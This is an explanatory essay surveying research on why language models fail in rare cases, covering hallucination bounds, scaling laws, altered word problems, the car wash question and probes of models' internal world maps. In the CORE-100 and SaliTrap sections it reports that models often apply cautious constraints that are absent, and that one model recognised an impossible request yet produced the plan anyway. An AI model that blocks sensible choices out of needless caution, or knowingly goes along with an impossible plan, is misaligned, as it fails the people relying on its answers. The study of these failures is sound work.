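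The estimate is least reliable when the distribution changes, for instance when users ask about things that people seldom write about. It also counts only whether something is new, not whether the model gets it wrong, and a new sum needs no new knowledge. (Extreme-value methods, which extrapolate from the worst results in a sample to a much larger number of queries, forecast failures more directly.)

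The estimate leads to a lower limit on hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday, and imagine training data without a single error. Their argument needs the model to be calibrated: roughly, the statements it produces with a certain probability must turn up about that often in real text. If 5% of the facts in real text are new, a calibrated model must also produce something new about 5% of the time. It has no way to tell which new statements are true, and nearly all the plausible ones are false. With a probability of at least 99%,

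hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where MF is the share of the training facts that appear exactly once. For a perfectly calibrated model in the example above, the last term is 7/1,000 = 0.7%. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, the model must hallucinate at least about 4.3% of the time.

For birthdays this formula is useless. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so the third term alone comes to 300/364, or 82%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a better bound by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model can do the second task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds a threshold. They prove that

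err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the rate of false output, err_judge is the rate of wrong judgements on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. A model that can only guess misjudges half the mixture, and the bound then approaches 100%. For arbitrary facts, the result is again close to the share that appear once. If that share is 20% for birthdays and there are a billion training examples, a calibrated model must get at least about 19% wrong. The bound can hardly be improved, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that errs at about this rate.

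Both proofs depend on calibration, the assumption that released models most clearly fail to meet. Training to predict text pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can push it away. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no later training. For example, a system that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. They attribute the persistence of hallucination largely to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a score. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − 9(1 − p) points for answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

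*Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the earlier bound no longer rules anything out when the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship on models and found that it held in the expected direction, but the size of the effect varied a great deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

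The bounds make a model's rate of failure easier to predict, because it follows from a count of the training data, but they don't help predict what the model will say when it fails. For example, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, none in the right season, when it was asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

### How often a model has seen something

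Most things are neither absent from the training data nor everywhere in it. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured what happens in between. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how many training examples showed each concept in the picture and also named it in the caption. The 34 models were of two types: some match pictures with descriptions, and others generate pictures from text. Performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency f:

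performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f.

If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten percentage points, the next ten points require 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that require 90,000 more. The relationship held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

They then collected 130,000 pictures of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Models' accuracy on these pictures was up to 20 points lower than on a standard test. But the gap narrowed among the larger models, where each additional point on the standard test went with about 1.6 additional points on the rare concepts. This is evidence against the claim that scale doesn't help with rare concepts.

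The formula compares common and rare concepts within a given model, so it doesn't predict how a bigger model would do. It also treats concepts as separate items, so it wouldn't fit a model that could combine familiar concepts to recognise a new one, as in Harnad's zebra example. The models tested were small by current standards, and the curve may have a different slope in a model that can reason about a description before it answers.

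For language, later work connects frequency with underspecification. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared small language models that differed only in their seed, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how far apart two copies' probabilities for the next token were:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)),

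where p and q are the two copies' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero when the copies agree exactly. Early in training, the copies all learned how common each word is and became very similar. They moved apart once they began to use context, even though each of them was still getting better at predicting text. Later the larger ones slowly came together again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On frequent tokens the copies agreed well at the end. On rare ones they were further apart than before training, though this comparison flatters the untrained models, which agree only because they consider every token about equally likely.

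The models came from a set of fifty training runs, and *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that accuracy on standard tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. The models had similar scores but disagreed about rare words, as step 3 of the access argument predicts. The same experiment counts against step 4, because adding parameters reduced the disagreement between seeds without giving the models any new access to the world. It is unknown whether this continues in models a thousand times larger.

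### Is the improvement fast enough?

Even if scale helps, it may help too slowly to matter. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, start from the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, to the resources used in training. They treat the loss as an error ε that shrinks as a power of the resources N:

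ε = (N/N_c)^−α,

where N_c is a constant. The exponent α was 0.075 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computing power. Even with a generous 0.1, a tenfold reduction in error takes 10^(1/0.1) = 10^10, or ten billion times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists consider slow, has an exponent of 0.5 and needs only a hundred times more. Coveney and Succi conclude that raising reliability to scientific standards in this way is intractable. They suggest that the outputs of language models have heavy tails, in which extreme values are fairly common, so that uncertainty declines very slowly as data accumulate. They offer this as a plausible explanation and do not prove it.

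The calculation is correct, but loss is a poor measure of reliability, as Coveney and Succi partly concede. A model that expects "big" where the text has "large" has a higher loss but hasn't made a mistake that matters. Loss is also an average in which rare situations have almost no weight, so it could fall slowly while behaviour in edge cases improved quickly, or the reverse. Coveney and Succi also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and can revise their steps. The leading models are now reasoning models. Measurements of how often successive models fail are better evidence of reliability.

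Another objection is that no model can reduce the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure how a stranger will finish the sentence "My favourite colour is". If this minimum loss, or floor, is subtracted, the exponent for the remainder is about 1/3, so reducing the remainder tenfold takes a thousand times the resources. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that this does not make scaling more effective, because for large N the floor makes up most of the loss and the total falls as slowly as before.

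The reply is right about the total loss, but the avoidable part is a better measure of improvement. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and the avoidable part is 0.3. A thousandfold increase in resources would cut the avoidable part by nine tenths, to 0.03, while the total would fall only from 2.0 to 1.73. That increase would still be very expensive, so the economic worry remains in a milder form.

A single exponent may also be the wrong way to describe scaling. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that an apparent limit on improvement is specific to the task, resource and range of budgets. The cause may be noise that no model could remove, or a temporary bottleneck that longer training or a different design would overcome. Both produce similar curves over a short range.

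### What perception would change

The result that bears most directly on missing perception concerns information that is absent when the model answers. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer without the input X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty X removes. Suppose one of four bolts on a machine is loose, and each is equally likely to be the loose one. The uncertainty is two bits. If the user's description rules out two of the bolts, it removes one bit, so R* = 1/2. More parameters, data or computing power can't raise this limit, but a photograph showing which bolt is loose would raise it to 1. Majumdar distinguishes gaps like this, which more context can close, from gaps that remain because there is no single right answer, as when a user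 asks for a good poem.

The proof assumes that the model's only information about the missing context comes from the input. That is doubtful for general knowledge, which Majumdar counts as part of the context, because a model may have learned it in training. The assumption is much safer for a fact like the state of a particular bolt this morning. In that case the access argument is correct, and scale cannot help. The model would need an observation made when the question is asked, not a lifetime of seeing and touching.

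The other results would apply even to a learner with excellent senses. Some of the clearest cases of underspecification, and the whole study of concept frequency, come from models that take in images. A birdwatcher who has seen 50 species exactly once in 1,000 sightings should expect about a 5% chance that the next bird will be a new species, however good the binoculars are. Perception would supply data on things people seldom write down, so some situations that are rare in text would become common in the data, but many others would still be rare.

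The mathematics changes more when a learner can act to gather its own evidence. The Good–Turing estimate and the hallucination bounds assume that a learner takes whatever examples arrive. A doctor who needs to know how long patients stay infectious can go and find out, and one well-chosen observation may settle a question that a million more case counts would leave open.

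## Experiments that alter familiar questions

The proofs don't establish how often the chatbots people use go wrong in unusual cases. Researchers can test for brittleness directly by taking a question that models answer well, changing one fact in it, and checking whether the answer changes only when it should.

These experiments can also help find the cause of a failure. An altered question looks familiar, so a model that has only learned what usually follows such wording will give the usual answer. Researchers can then ask it directly about the fact it missed. If it can't state the fact, more contact with the world might have helped. If it can state the fact but didn't use it, the failure is harder to explain with the access argument.

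### Arithmetic with irrelevant details

The best-known experiment of this kind altered school arithmetic. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of about 8,500 that may have been in the models' training data. They made 50 variants of each problem by changing the names and numbers, and the 25 models they tested tended to do worse on the variants. They also added clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a problem is unusually small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Giving models worked examples with similar clauses did not prevent the errors, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning was mostly pattern matching.

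The effect of new names and numbers is less certain than it first seemed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that part of the study on 20 of the models. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably fail most of its fifty variants, so the variants are not independent tests. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this accounted for the effect in four of those eight models.

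*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, examined the irrelevant clauses. Apple had not released them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and models lost about as much accuracy on these as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then sorted the new clauses and classed only 117 as truly irrelevant. One of the 117 mentions unpaid days off in February, in a problem about a later period. One of the rejected clauses adds that the goods cost €12 each last month, so the reader has two prices to choose from. On the 117 irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between zero and two percentage points of accuracy, too little to distinguish from chance.

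The replication used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, before Apple's study came out, so progress since then can't explain the difference. More likely, many of the "irrelevant" clauses were ambiguous, and the models made a reasonable guess about why somebody would mention them. But GPT-5.5 did the sorting, and it might class clauses that confuse models as ambiguous, so the sorting may have removed some clauses that would mislead a model but not a careful person.

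*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) avoids this difficulty by building each problem from a graph of which quantity depends on which, so that the added details do not affect the answer. Models still made more mistakes as the number of added details grew, and mistakes rose faster in problems with more steps. Training on difficult examples reduced the mistakes, including on problems that differed from the training examples. Accuracy also fell in other tests, at least for models from 2025. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bengali, two irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which changed the meaning of GSM8K problems, reports a drop of 2.0% to 8.8% for OpenAI's o3, depending on how strictly it filtered the new versions.

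Solving a word problem doesn't require sight or touch, so these results are evidence of brittleness but provide little evidence about perception. Training on difficult examples helped, which is also evidence against the claim that more text cannot help.

### The car wash question

Unlike word problems, which state every fact needed to solve them, practical questions usually leave out the obvious ones. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

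The AI company Opper then put the question to many more systems. In its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, only five models answered correctly in every repeated trial. Opper also had 10,000 people choose between the two answers, and 71.5% chose driving, a better result than 48 of the 53 models achieved. The rest got it wrong despite a lifetime of physical experience, though some may have clicked without reading carefully.

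The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash is an edge case, though its wording is ordinary. People seldom ask it because they know the answer. They do ask whether to walk or drive other short distances, and the sensible answer is usually to walk. A model that follows this common pattern will wrongly recommend walking to the car wash.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how models weigh the distance against the need for the car. They used seven models whose parameters are public, varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and calculated

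s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer at distance d. A positive score favours walking. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative and flat, because the distance would make no difference. No model showed this. In all seven, the score fell with distance along much the same curve as for the coffee shop, but lower by a roughly constant amount:

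s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, with δ below zero.

The unstated need for the car therefore makes walking a less likely answer, but doesn't always make driving the more likely one. For example, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a score of 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. The difference of 3.5 means that the need for the car cut the odds of walking by a factor of e^3.5 ≈ 33, but the odds were still e^4.9 ≈ 134 to 1 in favour of walking. As the distance increases, driving first becomes the more likely answer at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

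Only one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving for all six phrasings of the car wash question. Its curve falls with distance like the others. But its initial preference for walking is weak, with a score of only 0.9 for coffee at 10 metres, so a shift about the size of Qwen3-32B's takes the score below zero. Someone who had seen only its answers to the car wash question would have concluded that it understood the problem.

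Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the model had written anything, so the curves describe an immediate answer. A model that first reasons in writing could answer differently.

The regularity of these failures matters more for predictability than their number. Anyone who knew a model's curve for coffee, and its shift for the car wash at one distance, could forecast its answer at most other distances. Accidents of training therefore don't seem to have settled this behaviour, contrary to step 3 of the access argument. They may still explain why the shift differs so much between models. It was −10.1 for the version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, −4.9 with 8 billion, −7.1 with 14 billion and −2.9 with 32 billion. All four versions preferred walking for every phrasing, so more parameters did not solve the problem within this family. However, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded where the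 version with 20 billion parameters failed.

### Removing the hidden constraint

To see how widespread such failures are, Li and colleagues tested 14 models on the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts they wrote. In 142 of the prompts, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price suggests one option, but an unstated constraint rules it out. The models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average. The average was 61.5% when the constraint was that an object must be at the destination, as with the car wash, and 82–93% for the other kinds of constraint. In 19 scenarios written in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

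A right answer to such a prompt doesn't show why the model gave it. The model may recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it recommends the cautious option in most questions of this type. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can ask the model about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the right answer is to walk.

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios in matched versions. One small edit removes the constraint and leaves the rest of the text alone. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for instance, removes the problem that the object is too heavy to carry. Ten models answered each version seven times in July 2026. Selectivity measures whether a model's choice follows the constraint:

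S = p_A − p_R.

Here p_A is the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, and p_R is the share that still respect it after the edit removes the constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 respected the constraint in all its answers when the constraint applied and in 18% when it didn't, so its selectivity was S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always took the cautious option would have a p_A of 1 but a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0.

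Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The people who rated the scenarios scored 0.87. However, a scenario entered the test only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the right action. This rule removed scenarios that people find hard or debatable, so a new group of people would probably score lower. The car wash scenario from HOB failed this validation even after a rewrite.

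All ten models acted on a constraint that was absent more often than they missed one that was real. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 scenarios, and there was no scenario in which it usually chose the tempting option in both. Across all ten models and 100 scenarios, a model usually got both versions wrong in only one case. Random guessing would get both wrong in about a quarter of cases, so the errors are systematic. In most scenarios, one could have predicted that a failing model would be too cautious.

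Constraints on physical presence are the exception. For these, the models missed real constraints more often than they applied constraints that weren't there. The table gives averages across models.

| What the constraint concerns | Example | Correct in HOB | Respected when it applies (CORE-100) | Respected when absent (CORE-100) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% | 0.54 |
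| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is unfit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% | 0.78 |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.72 |

CORE-100 also includes an irrelevant-clause test, in which Li and colleagues added a harmless detail to each scenario, such as the colour of the couch's cover. The detail changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, which agrees with the replication of Apple's test on its clear cases. A clause of similar length that stated the constraint helped the weaker models considerably, raising Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%.

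General advice to the models was less useful. GPT-5.4 gained nine points on the 500 prompts of HOB when it was told to list the necessary conditions before answering. But on the matched scenarios, the same instruction made it apply more constraints that were absent, and its selectivity fell by 0.04. Li and colleagues planned 12 such comparisons in advance, with three instructions and four models. Selectivity rose reliably in only one of them, by 0.04.

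### Knowing a fact and not using it

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested several ways of helping Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide whether to walk or drive to a car wash, with 20 runs for each. Without help, the model recommended walking every time. When Jo added a description of the user, including that their car was parked in the driveway, the model answered correctly in six runs. When Jo instead told it to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it answered correctly in 17. This instruction contains no facts about cars, which suggests the model already knew that the car had to be there. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

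When the model answered wrongly in the runs without help, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself 95% of the time. The question is leading but doesn't supply the answer, so the model must have had the relevant knowledge.

Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), shows that such a remedy can be fragile. With the short instruction, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs. Jo then placed the same four steps inside a commercial interview coach's prompt, which has more than 60 lines, and accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt also includes an instruction to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made the model commit to an answer before it had reasoned. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and went on to explain correctly that the car had to be there,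 so the failure was not due to a lack of knowledge about cars. A developer who had seen 100 successes would hardly have expected a rule about style to cause such failures.

Jo's experiments used only one question and never removed the constraint, so we can't tell whether the four steps made the model attend to the car or just made it favour driving. The wording of the 17 successful answers suggests that it attended to the car.

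In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between knowing something and using it on a larger scale. Their test, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 impossible requests. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, the user plans to study hard the day after tomorrow to raise the mark from an exam that is already over. The requests contain six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating. To pass, a response must say early on that the request is impossible and must not provide the plan anyway.

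The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had caused a model to fail, so these figures do not estimate everyday error rates. If the model under test spotted the trap, another model rewrote the request to hide it better. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the four models used to find difficult requests. The grading is also strict, because a response fails if it begins to calculate before raising the objection.

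GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, identified the trap early in 44.0% of all cases and produced the plan anyway. Because these responses mention the trap, failure to detect it is a poor explanation. Training that rewards doing what the user asks seems a more likely cause.

Wu and colleagues returned to such cases with four models, this time leaving out the story and the numbers and asking only whether the impossible step was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90–97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have the relevant knowledge and that the task suppresses it. However, the re-test covers only cases in which the model had already noticed the trap, so it provides little evidence about responses that never mentioned a problem.

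In another experiment, which does cover those responses, Wu and colleagues told two models before every request to check whether the tools, materials and conditions met the basic requirements of the task. Although this advice doesn't identify the trap, GLM-5.1 avoided it 57.4% of the time, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 42.5%, up from 13.4%. Since a pass requires the right explanation, the models must have known the relevant fact in many cases where they had failed to use it. SaliTrap has no feasible versions of its requests, so the experiment doesn't test whether the advice also makes models object to sensible plans, as some of Li and colleagues' instructions did.

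Newer models tend to do better on these tests. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of the traps, up from 44.5% for its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. With Jo's short instruction, accuracy on the car wash question rose from 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 100% for Sonnet 4.6. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, Claude Opus 4.8 answered once and recommended driving because the car has to be at the car wash. The car wash question was famous by then, so later models may have learned the answer from discussions of it. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

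### Why physical presence might be harder

The best support for the access argument in these experiments is that the failures are concentrated on questions that depend on physical presence. People have little reason to write down that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but anyone who has arrived somewhere without something they needed has learned this kind of fact from experience.

But other physical constraints cause much less trouble. People judge by feel whether they can carry a sofa, from its weight and their grip, yet models answered 91.0% of the capability questions in HOB correctly. They did worse on closed shops and on services that a business doesn't offer, which have little to do with the senses. The presence scenarios are also unusual in that they all combine the constraint with a cue about nearness or speed. Nearness cues misled models the most, with 74.0% accuracy on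 those prompts against 83–91% for the other cues. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from a strong habit of recommending a walk for short distances.

Access to the world also doesn't easily explain the differences between models. On the presence scenarios of CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respected the constraint every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. GPT-5.4, which accepts images, did so only 47% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepSeek R1, which takes only text. There were only 16 such scenarios, and these models differ in many ways besides their inputs, but a model can evidently do well on them with text input alone.

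The results of SaliTrap are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 30.3% of the traps in which a tool lacked a necessary physical property, such as the open funnel, and 63.1% of those that depended on a rule, such as paying in a supermarket with amusement-park tokens. GPT-5.5 did better on the physical traps, avoiding 52.8% of them and 46.4% of the rule-based ones. Requests about unsuitable tools also contained more numbers than the others, and in every category failures were more common when requests contained more numbers.

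A weaker version of the access argument survives these objections. Physical experience might help someone recall a fact at the right moment, even if they could also have learned it from a book. For example, a person who pictures the trip to the car wash sees themselves arriving on foot with nothing to wash. Testing this would require two models that differ only in how much physical experience they had in training, and none of these experiments compared such models. Jo's results do show that a written instruction can also help a model recall the fact, though another instruction can interfere.

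## Tests for a map of the world inside a model

Altered questions can show that a model failed to use a fact, but not what it learned in training. To find out more, researchers can train a model on sequences from a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street grid. The model gets only the moves or the turns. If it works out the layout of the board or the streets from these, then indirect access was enough to learn the layout, at least in that world. If it predicts well without working out the layout, it may make mistakes in situations the sequences rarely covered.

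### Reading facts from a model's activity

A model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict a fact from these numbers. For *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the names of places and of works such as songs and films. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and looked for the matrix W that minimises

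‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A holds the activations for one name, and the same row of Y holds the place's latitude and longitude or the work's date. The second term keeps the numbers in W small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual names. The probe recovered a map of the world from the activations, although the models had learned about these places from text. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), which reused the data, found that the 7-billion-parameter model represents time and space along curved shapes.

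An earlier experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations, but only with a non-linear probe, one more complicated than the formula above. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) found that a linear probe also works if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) recovered the board layout from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy.

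A probe may succeed because it has learned to do the task itself, even if the model never worked out the fact. Charles Jin of MIT checked for this with a model trained on programs that steer a simulated robot. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Jin changed what the instructions mean to see whether the probe would adapt. The probe did not adapt, which suggests that the model was tracking the robot. A fact can also be present in the activations without affecting the output, so researchers edit the activations and check that the output changes to match, as both early Othello studies did.

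### A street map learned from taxi rides

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained separate models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths that imitate changing traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence contains the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" and "NE".

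The models did well on the usual tests. Nearly all of their next turns were legal, and so were 96–99% of their complete routes between new pairs of points. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. A probe identified the current intersection 91–99% of the time, depending on the training data.

But legal next turns are weak evidence of a correct map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

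They therefore tested longer continuations. Suppose two rides reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination. Any series of turns that is legal after one ride is legal after the other, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations for both. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, models scored 0.10 when trained on shortest paths, 0.05 when trained on noisy shortest paths and 0.50 when trained on random walks.

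To see what was wrong, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. An algorithm kept the real intersections, matched each turn to a real street if it could, and added a new street if none fitted. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

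The errors had little effect on ordinary routes but a large effect when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. A model with a correct map would have produced only valid routes, even with the detours.

| Chance of replacing each turn | Valid routes, shortest paths | Valid routes, noisy shortest paths | Valid routes, random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
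| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Routes in the shortest-path data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of replacement, 0.99^38 ≈ 68% of routes of that length contain no detour, and 69% of the model's routes were valid. So a single detour was probably enough to ruin most routes. The random-walk model did much better, but its share of valid routes fell to 51% when each turn had a 75% chance of replacement and the replacement was always the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

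### A faulty map, or a good map misread

A model can produce impossible routes because its map is wrong, or because its map is good but it tracks its position incorrectly. We can't tell which from the routes alone, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model.

They found a distinct pattern for nearly every intersection. From these patterns they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. They then subtracted the pattern for the current intersection and added the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they used a random intersection's pattern. They could also read latitude and longitude from the patterns, although the training data contained only labels for places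 and compass directions. So this model had learned a good map from sequences alone and used it to choose turns.

The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. The correct pattern is usually strong enough to prevent confusion, but it becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then dominate. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the routes used to draw the map. Many mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct pattern throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The same change raised success from 63.1% to 71.9% on the test in which the model has to handle its least likely turns.

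The models trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections from the models' activations. The much higher figures from the earlier probe, 91% and 92%, are averages over rides, which give busy intersections more weight. That may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different kinds of probe.

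In the taxi study, near-perfect accuracy on ordinary routes gave no warning of failure in any of the models. But someone who could inspect the random-walk model would know to expect failures roughly when it was late in a long ride and far from the destination. These failures don't look like the unforeseeable accidents in step 3 of the access argument.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

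A model may also predict a process well without representing what causes it. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them with a gravitational force, F = G·m₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

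They then trained the model further on a small number of examples of the force on a planet. If it already represented masses and distances, it should have learned the rest of the forces easily, but its predictions were poor. Software that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of the model's predictions. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same software recovered Newton's law every time.

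One possible objection is that the model could not have worked out the planets' masses from their positions, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same orbit around a star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. Since the masses stay the same within a system, the model only had to learn how force changes with distance.

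They also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told what the values measured, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. The models had been trained on plenty of physics text, so this looks more like the car wash problem, where a model has a fact but doesn't use it, than a lack of information.

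Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the way the positions were encoded. The orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing told it that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. It had to learn this from the data and did so only roughly. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned ordering followed

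1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of coordinate tokens, D is the number of training tokens, and R² is 1 when the ordering is perfect. Doubling V therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same. With 7,000 coordinate tokens, extra data brought diminishing returns, and making the model's internal lists of numbers longer hardly helped.

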